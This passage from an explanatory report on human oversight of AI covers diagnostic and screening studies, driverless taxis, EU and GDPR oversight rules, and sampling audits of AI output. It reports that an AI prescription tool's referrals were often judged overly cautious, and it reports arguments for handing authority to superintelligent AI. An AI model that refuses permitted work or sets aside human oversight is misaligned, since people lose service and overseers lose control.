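People can also fail by trusting an AI too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a randomised study of 227 radiologists by Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but its help did not improve their average accuracy, because they gave its output too little weight. Rajpurkar proposes letting the AI read the cases where its confidence is high and leaving the rest to clinicians.

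Some evidence supports dividing the work this way. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, the AI was better than a typical person at checking facts overall, but worse than people when its own confidence was low. But *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that combining human and AI judgements added only 0.4 percentage points to the AI's accuracy. People were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of items, so even choosing the better judgement every time could have added at most 8.9 points.

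The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined people and AI models were the most accurate, because the two made different mistakes. This is evidence for pooling several opinions, which differs from having one person make the final decision.

### The Microsoft diagnosis study

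Microsoft published a comparison in *Science* in October 2026 involving its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. The system decides what to ask about a patient and which tests to order, then revises its diagnosis as results come in. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reports that it does this by simulating a panel of clinical experts.

Microsoft's AI diagnostic system was right on 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians were right on 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

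The study compared the AI with individual physicians but did not test a physician reviewing the AI's diagnosis, so it doesn't show whether review would help or harm. A rough calculation suggests that review could help only a little. Of 100 very hard cases, the AI gets 17 wrong. If a physician would get 36% of those right, and always knew when to overrule the AI, the pair would solve six more cases than the AI alone. Wrongly overruling six of the AI's 83 correct diagnoses would cancel that gain.

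The calculation may be too pessimistic, since a physician might recognise a wrong diagnosis without knowing the right one, and could then ask for another test. But the cases the AI gets wrong are probably harder than average for people too, which would make the calculation too optimistic. Microsoft plans a hospital study in Boston that will compare the system's assessments with physicians' independent ones. As described, the study won't resolve this either, because the physicians won't be checking the AI's work.

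### Rare errors are easier to miss

The formula treats the detection rate as fixed, but it probably falls as errors become rarer. The best evidence comes from research on visual search. In a 2005 experiment published in *Nature*, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

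People who seldom find anything give up each search sooner and need stronger evidence before they answer "yes". Both habits make sense for someone who wants to be right as often as possible, because when only 1% of searches contain something to find, a person who always answers "nothing there" is right 99% of the time.

Some of the misses may happen because people press the wrong key. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff showed in 2007 that people missed far fewer rare targets if they could correct their last answer, which suggests that they had been pressing "no" out of habit. Wolfe's group later found that allowing corrections helped less in harder searches.

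The effect also appears among experts. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped mammograms with known answers into the normal workload of a breast screening programme, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a laboratory set in which half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

Detection also declines during long watches. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth imitated the work of radar operators by having people watch a clock hand for an occasional double jump. They detected fewer of the jumps after half an hour. Low detection at the start of a shift suggests that reviewers miss errors because errors are rare, while a decline during the shift suggests failing vigilance. Reviewers of good AI output may have both problems.

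Checking a letter against a policy differs from searching for a shape in a picture, so these percentages may not carry over. But suppose an AI's error rate falls from 2% to 0.2% and the clerks' detection rate falls from 50% to 30%. Among 10,000 letters, the number of errors that reach customers drops from 100 to 14, but the number the clerks catch also drops, from 100 to six. At $3 to review each letter, the insurer then pays $5,000 for each error caught.

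### Breast screening with fewer readers

Two radiologists traditionally read each mammogram in European screening programmes. In MASAI, a Swedish trial, AI-supported reading found more cancers. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, according to Lund University. It also marked suspicious areas for them.

ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that a first analysis in 2023 showed 44% less reading work for radiologists, and a later one showed a rise in detected cancers. Neither result could show how many cancers AI-supported screening missed. To measure this, the researchers had to count interval cancers, which Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, define as cancers that screening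 did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of the last one.

HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives the final figures for 105,934 women. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard double reading, or about 82 and 93 women. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial only had to show that AI support was no worse. According to epocrates, 98.5% of women without cancer were correctly cleared in both groups. Standard reading caught 73.8% of cancers, and AI-supported reading caught significantly more.

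This is strong evidence for removing the second reader from most mammograms, but a radiologist still read every image in the trial. The two years of follow-up could also reveal cancers that both the radiologist and the AI had missed. Gathering this kind of evidence takes so long that developers may have replaced the AI with a newer version before the results arrive.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

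Utah went further on paper in January 2026, when it began a pilot in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The AI asks the patient questions, checks the prescription history and either recommends renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new prescription, change a treatment or handle controlled substances.

Doctronic's earlier evidence was thin for a system meant to work alone. Techdatorom's *Utah becomes first state to pilot AI for prescription renewals* cites co-founder Adam Oskowitz's statement that the AI's plans matched physicians' plans in 99.2% of 500 cases. Utah therefore planned to withdraw the doctors in three phases. According to Healthesystems, a physician reviews each renewal for 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy in the first phase. In the second, physicians review renewals for the next 1,000 patients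 after they reach the pharmacy. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead says that 10% of cases are checked in the second phase, followed by random sampling in the third.

Seven months after the partnership began, the pilot was still in its first phase, with doctors reviewing the AI's decisions. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. Of every 100 of these recommendations, the first doctor agreed with 91 and a second doctor approved about six of the other nine, leaving about three that neither approved. The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to doctors, who considered 31% of these referrals overly cautious.

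These figures probably make the AI look better than it is. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, the doctor might see nothing wrong. The standard was also generous, since a renewal counted as appropriate if either of two doctors approved it. But doctors also disagree with each other's prescriptions, and a request for more information doesn't mean the renewal would have hurt anyone.

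About three months into Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had given the office analyses of cases where the AI and doctors disagreed, which put the risk at minor to moderate at worst. The office also said it had no robust evidence of benefits yet. The state's medical licensing board objected to the pilot and asked for its suspension in April. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* reports that the state responded that every recommendation in the first phase goes to a physician. The state's defense of the pilot therefore relied on physician review, which it intends to remove.

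### Taxis without drivers

Driverless taxis are the clearest case of removing the person who could step in. In October 2020, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, began offering the public rides in Phoenix with nobody behind the wheel.

Waymo's evidence at that point came mostly from 6.1 million miles of automated driving in the area, nearly all with a trained driver ready to take over. When a driver did take over, Waymo's engineers simulated what the car would have done otherwise. They counted 47 collisions and minor contacts, 29 of which happened only in simulation. The simulations measured how much the drivers were preventing, and an organisation needs to know this about its reviewers before it dismisses them. An insurer could do the same by recording each correction its clerks make and estimating what the letter would have cost if it had gone out uncorrected.

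Later results support Waymo's decision. In a 2025 paper, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries or deaths. Such crashes are rare, so the exact percentage is uncertain. The paper covers too few miles to establish how often the cars kill people, because American drivers average about one death per 80 million miles.

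Waymo still employs remote staff to assist its cars, but they don't drive the cars or watch every trip. When a car's software has low confidence, for example about whether a road is closed, it can send staff a question, and the car then continues driving itself. This leaves people very little to review, and the software will probably never send a question when it makes a mistake with high confidence.

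Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, had to put people back in its cars after an accident in October 2023. A human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise also had remote staff, but they had no realistic chance of stopping a manoeuvre that took a few seconds.

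California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because regulators said that the company had withheld information about the crash. Cruise stopped driverless service across the country and recalled the software in all 950 of its cars. It returned to the roads in 2024 with safety drivers at the wheel, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service that December. (Amazon's reported return to senior sign-off for AI-assisted code would be a milder reversal, though the company denies it.)

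### What the average leaves out

Nothing is wrong with the formula for cheap, independent errors whose rate is known and steady. Cruise's crash shows how much those conditions exclude.

An organisation seldom knows L, the average cost of an error. Suppose an AI gets 0.2% of an insurer's 10,000 letters a year wrong. Each error has a 99% chance of costing $500 and a 1% chance of costing $1 million, perhaps because it leads to a lawsuit. With only 20 errors a year, the insurer will see no million-dollar error in about four years out of five. In those years it would estimate L at $500 from its records, and each review would appear to lose about $4.50. The true average is about $10,500, so each review is worth about $5.50. An insurer that relied on a few years of records without a million-dollar error would stop reviews that save it money on average.

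The best response is to choose which letters to review by type, since claims that could lead to lawsuits are usually recognisable. The insurer could then send most letters unread, and this works as long as the expensive errors occur in the types of letter where people expect them.

The error rate p can also change without warning. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed thousands of them, but they sometimes sent requests for confirmation to remote staff. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and cars waiting in the road added to the congestion. A staffing level that suited normal days was too low when people were most needed. In the insurer's office, a new policy wording or a flood could have a similar effect. Reviewers may miss such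 a change, as the heart-sound experiment showed, but removing them eliminates any chance that they will catch it.

When many copies of an AI share an error, catching it once is more valuable than the formula implies. If a clerk finds that the AI misreads a clause, the insurer can fix every later letter that cites it. This is a reason to review a sample of the letters rather than all of them. Suppose a new fault spoils 5% of the 1,000 letters an office sends each day. Clerks who read 20 random letters a day and recognise the fault in half the letters that have it have a 92% chance of finding it within five days. They would find it sooner if they read all 1,000, but that would be 50 times as much work.

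Organisations also tend to give better AI more important work. An insurer that trusts its AI to write letters may next let it settle claims, and later let it decide which claims to fight in court. The error rate on the old work falls, but L rises with each new task and p may too. Human review can therefore become unnecessary for one task after another while the amount of work that needs it stays the same.

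The most serious problem is that somebody has to measure the error rate, p. An insurer can't learn how often its own letters are wrong from five years of falling error rates on benchmarks, and few complaints may mean only that customers haven't noticed the errors. Demonstrating a very low error rate also requires many checks that find no errors, so confirming the lower rate takes more checking as the AI improves.

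Some fields get much of this information without reviewers. A taxi that hits something produces a crash report, so Waymo could remove the driver and still learn how well its cars drove. Similarly, doctors eventually find most cancers that screening misses. But an insurer gets no such report when it wrongly refuses a customer who then gives up. If it stops reviewing refusals altogether, it will no longer have an error rate to put into the formula.

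## Do law and accountability require a human reviewer in any case?

An insurer may have to keep people involved even if reviewing its AI's letters costs more than it saves. Besides catching errors, review keeps somebody answerable for each decision and in charge of the system, which would matter even if the AI almost never made mistakes. However, accountability rarely requires a person to approve every output. European law mostly requires that people be able to oversee a system and, for serious decisions about individuals, that a person really take part.

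Suppose an insurer's AI wrongly refuses one claim in 100,000. A clerk who read every refusal would prevent almost no errors. But a customer whose claim is refused still needs to know why, to have somebody with authority reconsider the decision, and to have somebody to sue if that fails. The insurer can provide all of this without a clerk reading each refusal before it is sent, as long as a competent person handles the appeal.

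### The EU's rules for high-risk AI

Most requirements in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. The category also includes AI that sets life and health insurance premiums, but probably not AI that writes letters about stained carpets.

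The current text of Article 14, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

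Article 14's awareness requirement is modest. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' first trial had taken a 20-hour course on AI, yet those who received flawed advice still did much worse than those who did not. Article 14 also sets no minimum detection rate, so regulators and courts will have to decide how many errors an "effective" overseer may miss.

A human on the loop could satisfy most of Article 14, because the article doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a list of suspects. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Under the Act's explanatory notes, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, these people may come from different organisations and may include the system's operator.

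Two people looking at the same blurred photograph will probably make some of the same mistakes, so the second check may add less than it seems to. The rule also doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Since police and border forces are obvious users of this technology, the exception could remove much of the protection.

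Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The authority requirement should help a clerk who can spot a wrong sum but has no power to stop the letter from going out. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it poses a serious risk, report serious incidents, and generally keep its logs for at least six months. If the system helps make decisions about people, the deployer must tell them.

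As of December 2026, neither article applies yet. An amending law, in force since 27 July, set later dates for both. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces that law.

| Type of system | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit checks | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
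| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Other systems already in use on the relevant date are exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A company that starts using a hiring tool in November 2027 and never changes it might therefore never have to comply. Most AI products change often, so how many stay exempt will depend largely on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change.

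McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody has explained how to meet or enforce the requirement, or who the overseer is supposed to be. The Act does tell the European Commission to issue guidelines on both articles. But *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that ordinary compliance tests aren't suited to such rules. An inspector can press a stop button to see if it works, but has no similar test of whether an overseer remains aware of automation bias. The same paper reports that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce similar but less specific rules on human involvement.

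### What counts as real human involvement?

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, limits automated decisions whether or not the AI Act classes the system as high-risk. Hogan Lovells' *Spanish DPA's guidelines for humanizing automated decisions* explains that Article 22, as European regulators read it, generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can demand that a human intervene.

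An insurer can't avoid the prohibition just by having a clerk click "approve". *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's regulator, the AEPD, cites European guidelines that require human involvement to be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

The British regulator ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?* gives the example of a factory that automatically monitors a worker's productivity and sets the worker's pay from the data. This decision is solely automated, but it would not be if somebody weighed up the result before applying it and was free to change it. The UK loosened its restrictions on solely automated decisions in a 2025 act, but the new rules still depend on whether human involvement is meaningful.

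The EU's Court of Justice was similarly strict in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. Having a loan officer make the final decision may therefore not be enough to avoid the rules on automated decisions.

A clerk who confirms 400 refusals in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. The insurer would struggle to show that this clerk considered all the relevant data, even if every refusal was correct. The GDPR can therefore require careful human work that the insurer would not consider worth the cost.

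### Who takes the blame?

Professional rules can make the reviewer personally responsible. The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the American boards that license and discipline doctors. Its policy *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) makes the physician "ultimately responsible" for using AI and accountable for any harm. A physician who follows an AI's recommendation should be able to give a reason. Following it without a reason may fall below the standard of care even if the patient recovers. A physician who rejects the recommendation should document why.

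The policy accepts that some algorithms are too complex for anyone to explain step by step. It still expects the physician to offer a reasonable interpretation of how the AI reached its output and to explain why following or ignoring that output meets the standard of care.

Ashoo questions whether physicians can still do what this policy assumes. To check an AI's medical answer, a physician must confirm that its sources exist, that it has interpreted them correctly, and that its conclusion follows from the sources as a whole and suits the patient. Confirming that the sources exist is easy, but checking the conclusion may require redoing the analysis, because an AI can summarise each study correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion.

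The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human may take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and the company behind it.

A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 shows why blame can be hard to divide. A self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. US investigators named her distraction as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about automation complacency. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

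Vasquez, the driver, could have watched the road and so wasn't simply a scapegoat. But Uber had assigned one person to watch a road where almost nothing went wrong, and people are known to do that job badly. It seems unfair that only Vasquez faced criminal punishment.

The same reasoning applies to doctors. A doctor can fairly be held responsible for accepting an AI's advice if they had the time, the sources and the freedom to ignore it, but should not take all the blame if their hospital imposed the AI and allows four minutes per patient. The FSMB's policy ties responsibility to a physician's choice to use AI, which is less convincing when an employer makes that choice. The AI Act is fairer on this point because Articles 14 and 26 put duties on providers and deployers, not on the individual overseer.

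Making physicians responsible also leaves a gap when no physician is involved. State boards regulate doctors and have no direct authority over their tools. In May 2026 the Federation of State Medical Boards set up a working group to focus on AI that performs clinical functions with little or no direct physician supervision (FSMB, 2026). Eleven organisations then urged the federation to press state boards to oppose AI prescription renewals until their legality, safety and accountability had been reviewed (Public Citizen, *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards*, 2026). If Utah's pilot reaches its last phase, most renewals will have no doctor for a board to discipline, so the state will have to hold the company responsible.

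### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green argued in a 2022 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, that requiring human oversight can do harm. Green examined 41 policies and found that they rely on people for oversight that the evidence suggests they can't do well. A human overseer can still make a flawed algorithm look safe, so a public agency can adopt one that it might otherwise have had to reject. When the algorithm harms somebody, the agency can blame the overseer. *Humanwashing* quotes Green's conclusion that the policies create a "loophole" through which agencies can "shirk accountability".

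*Humanwashing*, named after greenwashing, argues that the law gives companies a reason to claim human involvement without describing it. Some GDPR protections apply only to solely automated decisions. A proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, would also have excluded systems in which a human played a role.

According to the paper, the word "loop" adds to the confusion. Being "in the loop" can mean merely being kept informed or, as in an engineer's control loop, being able to change what a machine does. A company can use the phrase in the weaker sense and let customers assume the stronger one. The paper recommends asking what effect the person has on decisions and what evidence supports the claim.

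The best defence of Article 14 of the EU AI Act is that it requires people to be able to oversee a system effectively, not just to be present. A system they can't oversee effectively is unlawful, so a study showing that reviewers miss most of its errors becomes evidence against the provider. The article also directs oversight particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, which include accuracy and data quality. A provider therefore can't use an overseer to excuse a system that fails those requirements.

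Governments may also use bad algorithms whether or not anyone oversees them. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with averages from tax records. Staff had previously investigated discrepancies by hand, but the scheme largely removed that step. The government claimed about A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts from more than 400,000 people. A rule requiring oversight might not have stopped Robodebt, but the lack of one certainly didn't make the government more cautious.

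Human review can be valuable even if it doesn't improve accuracy. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) notes that oversight can promote dignity, legitimacy and accountability, though it doesn't consider oversight a panacea. Someone who loses a benefit may reasonably want to explain their circumstances to a person who can make an exception. But if the official never changes a decision, people get only the appearance of a hearing.

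Green's criticism is therefore strong against rules that only require a human somewhere in the process. Article 14 addresses this criticism on paper, but will do so in practice only if regulators demand evidence that overseers are effective. Green similarly proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the planned oversight works before they adopt the algorithm.

### Handing decisions to better AI

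In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about whether people should keep making decisions that AI could make better. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view argue that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less, and that refusing to hand over control in similar cases becomes irrational or even unethical.

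Mills also cited a February interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that people would "really want to turn it over" to AI when lives or safety were at stake. Amodei had also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Anthropic told Axios that Amodei has often advocated human control and that it trains its AI, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

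Executives at rival companies took the opposite position without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's Sam Altman said people should have agency over the future. He also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) in Newsweek.

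Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to democratic processes and that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He opposes letting AI govern society but thinks it is often desirable to let it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also thinks people should meaningfully supervise AI that helps build its successors.

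Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control while doing nothing different in their products. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with that criticism, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks.

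The two sides' stated positions are closer than their argument suggests, since both oppose AI rule and all of these companies sell products that automate work. Amodei's distinction is hard to apply to ordinary decisions. An AI that refuses an insurance claim completes a task from start to finish, but it also decides something important about a person's life. The GDPR's test is more useful here because it is based on the decision's effect on the person.

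The self-driving comparison supports removing a reviewer who no longer prevents accidents, but it doesn't show that nobody needs to be answerable. Companies that run driverless taxis have still been held accountable. For example, California suspended Cruise's permits after one of its driverless cars dragged a pedestrian.

In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 30 November 2026), British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to accept that humans must always retain control over AI systems. Britain will pursue this during its 2027 G20 presidency. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that the proposed "Manchester Compact" would cover people's ability to intervene, incident reporting, and independent safety checks.

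The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. An agreement to keep AI under human control would therefore commit governments to something nobody yet knows how to guarantee. It would also leave open how much people have to check, since a manager who can switch off the insurer's AI arguably controls it even if nobody reads the letters.

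## What does systematic monitoring require in practice?

Whoever runs a monitoring programme has to decide which outputs people read, measure how many errors those people miss, and set rules for changing the amount of review. Suppose our insurer's AI now produces 20,000 outputs a week. Clerks who spent five minutes on each would need 1,667 hours, the full working week of more than 40 people. If the insurer sorts outputs by risk and uses an AI monitor for the routine ones, it might need about 267 hours and let slightly fewer errors through than if clerks read everything. That estimate depends on how well the monitor and the clerks perform, so a good part of the 267 hours is spent measuring their performance.

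### Ranking the uses

The insurer first lists everything the AI does, and asks what an error could cost and whether anyone could undo it.

| Use | Outputs a week | Harm from a bad error | Can the insurer undo it? | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgements and directions to forms | 11,000 | A confused customer | Yes | Monitor and sampling |
| Requests for documents | 5,000 | Weeks of delay | Partly | Monitor and sampling |
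| Offers and payments under £5,000 | 3,200 | A wrong sum | Usually | Monitor and sampling, with a one-day hold |
| Refusals | 600 | A valid claim abandoned | Often not | Approval by a clerk |
| Offers and payments of £5,000 or more | 200 | A large sum lost | Rarely | Approval by a clerk |

It can't rank the uses by expected loss yet, because it doesn't know how often the AI gets each one wrong.

*VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework for AI agents in drug development, turns this kind of judgement into a score. It rates an agent's autonomy from 1 (it looks up text) to 10 (it changes its own decision rules), then multiplies that rating by factors for how hard the agent's actions are to reverse, how hard its work is to reconstruct, and how much it could affect patients. An agent that plans and runs epidemiological analyses scores 8 × 1 × 1 × 1.25 = 10, which counts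 as high risk.

Burugupalli and colleagues call their multipliers illustrative and suggest that other fields substitute their own kind of harm. An AI that sends an insurer's letters within set rules would get 7 for autonomy. An acknowledgement would then score 7, and a refusal, multiplied by 1.5 for reversibility and 1.5 for harm, would score 15.75. The order is right, but wrongly refusing a £20,000 claim is far more than twice as bad as sending a muddled acknowledgement. The insurer can therefore use the scores to rank uses, but shouldn't divide its clerks' time in proportion to them. Burugupalli and colleagues partly correct for this by setting a minimum risk category wherever patients could be seriously harmed.

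Two of their rules are worth adopting unchanged. An organisation should rate an agent by what it could reach through its tools and passwords, as well as by what it is supposed to do. A letter-writing AI that can also open the payments system therefore belongs in the bottom row of the table. The organisation should assign the rating before counting human review as a safeguard, because otherwise a weak reviewer can make a dangerous use look safe.

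### Keeping enough to reconstruct a case

If a customer appeals in March against a refusal sent in October, whoever investigates needs a record of what happened. Burugupalli and colleagues propose logging the inputs, the sources the AI retrieved, each use of a tool, the output, and the versions of the system. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies also record whether a person reviewed the output, how much AI helped with the review, how severe any defect was, and how long it took to discover.

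The insurer should also log what the clerk's screen showed at the time. Without that record, it can't tell whether the clerk overlooked the policy clause or never saw it, and the two problems need different remedies. The law may set a minimum period for keeping logs, but the insurer also needs them for as long as a customer can appeal or sue.

### Choosing when to check

A check can come too late or too early. Burugupalli and colleagues point out that a reviewer who sees only the final recommendation may be unable to notice that the AI failed to retrieve a document. An approval at the start gives little control over what the agent does afterwards.

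The best time for a clerk to review a refusal is after the AI has drafted the letter and before it goes out, with the claim file open beside it. The clerk should approve a large payment after the AI has filled in the account number, because an earlier approval would not stop the money going to the wrong person.

Clerks approve only refusals and large sums, which together make up 800 letters a week, or 4% of the total. At ten minutes each, this takes 133 hours a week. Adding the 5,000 document requests would take another 833 hours, and the refusals would be mixed in with thousands of letters that seldom matter.

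### Holding, undoing and stopping

The insurer can reduce the harm from some errors without anyone reading more outputs. It can hold smaller payments until the next working day, and move files that the AI tries to delete into an archive for 90 days. A hold gives a person time to see the monitor's warnings. It also makes customers wait, so there is little point in holding an acknowledgement.

Reviewers need the power to stop the whole system as well as block a single letter. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) adopts four conditions for an effective overseer from earlier work: the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over one's own state (such as not being exhausted), and the motivation to do the job properly. A clerk who sees three refusals citing the same wrong clause should be able to pause every refusal that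 cites it, without first finding a manager.

But the clerk usually can't repair the AI. Gaube and colleagues therefore divide oversight into layers. In the real-time layer, people correct or halt individual outputs. In the systemic layer, others look for patterns over days or weeks and redesign or retrain the system. A compliance layer enforces the rules. At the insurer, the clerk who pauses the refusals hands the problem to an analyst, who has the logs and the authority to change the AI's instructions.

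The insurer also needs a plan for the work that piles up after someone presses the stop button. Pausing document requests would leave 1,000 letters a day unwritten, and the clerks couldn't write them all at 20 minutes each. The insurer has to decide beforehand which letters can wait, and test the button now and then.

### How many outputs to audit

The other 19,200 outputs go out without a person reading them first, unless the monitor flags them. Each week the insurer picks 300 of these at random, and a clerk spends ten minutes checking each one. The insurer uses this sampling audit to measure the error rate, though it also corrects any errors it finds.

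Suppose the true error rate is 1% and the auditors recognise every error. A typical weekly sample of 300 then contains three errors, which is weak evidence because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%. After ten weeks, with 30 errors in 3,000 checks, the interval narrows to about 0.7% to 1.4%.

Finding no errors doesn't show that there are none. If the true error rate is p and the auditor recognises a share d of errors, the chance of finding nothing in n random checks is

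(1 − p × d)ⁿ

This falls to 5% when n × p × d is about 3. With 95% confidence, then, the error rate is at most

p = 3/(n × d)

If an auditor who never misses an error finds none in a random sample of n outputs, the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who reported operations without complications. It works for samples of more than about 30.

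| Error rate to rule out | Clean checks if auditors catch every error | Clean checks if they catch 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 500 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 50,000 |

At 300 checks a week, 5,000 checks take about 17 weeks and 50,000 take more than three years. Even a system that meets the limit will often fail the test. If the true rate were 0.05%, half the limit, auditors who catch 60% of errors would get through 5,000 checks without finding one only about 22% of the time. If they find exactly one error, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 and the insurer needs about 7,900 checks instead of 5,000.

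The insurer also has to restart the count when the supplier replaces the model, because the earlier checks were done on a model it no longer uses. An organisation that audits at this pace and changes models every three months will never show that any one of them makes errors in fewer than one in a thousand outputs.

### Sampling more where the risk is

Suppose 5% of the routine letters depend on handwritten receipts, which the AI often misreads. A random weekly sample of 300 letters would include only about 15 of these, so the insurer checks 100 more of them each week. Over four weeks, it checks 460 letters with handwritten receipts and finds 46 errors. It also checks 1,140 other letters and finds six errors.

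Adding these together gives 52 errors in 1,600 checks, or 3.25%, which is far too high because the insurer went looking for trouble. The right method weights each group by its share of all the letters:

0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 0.53% = 1.0%

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tested this method by grouping AI answers by the model's stated confidence. The models were badly overconfident, but the method still gave accurate estimates because it uses confidence only to form the groups, and people check a random sample from each. An insurer could therefore group letters by the AI's stated confidence even if that confidence is inaccurate.

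How the checks are spread across groups affects the accuracy of the estimate a good deal. With 200 human checks of GPT-5.5's answers, the estimate's typical error was 4.6 percentage points when the checks were split equally among groups and 2.5 points when they were split in proportion to group size. The insurer's 100 extra checks are useful for finding errors and learning about handwriting, but the 300 random ones provide most of the information about the overall rate.

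### What random sampling misses

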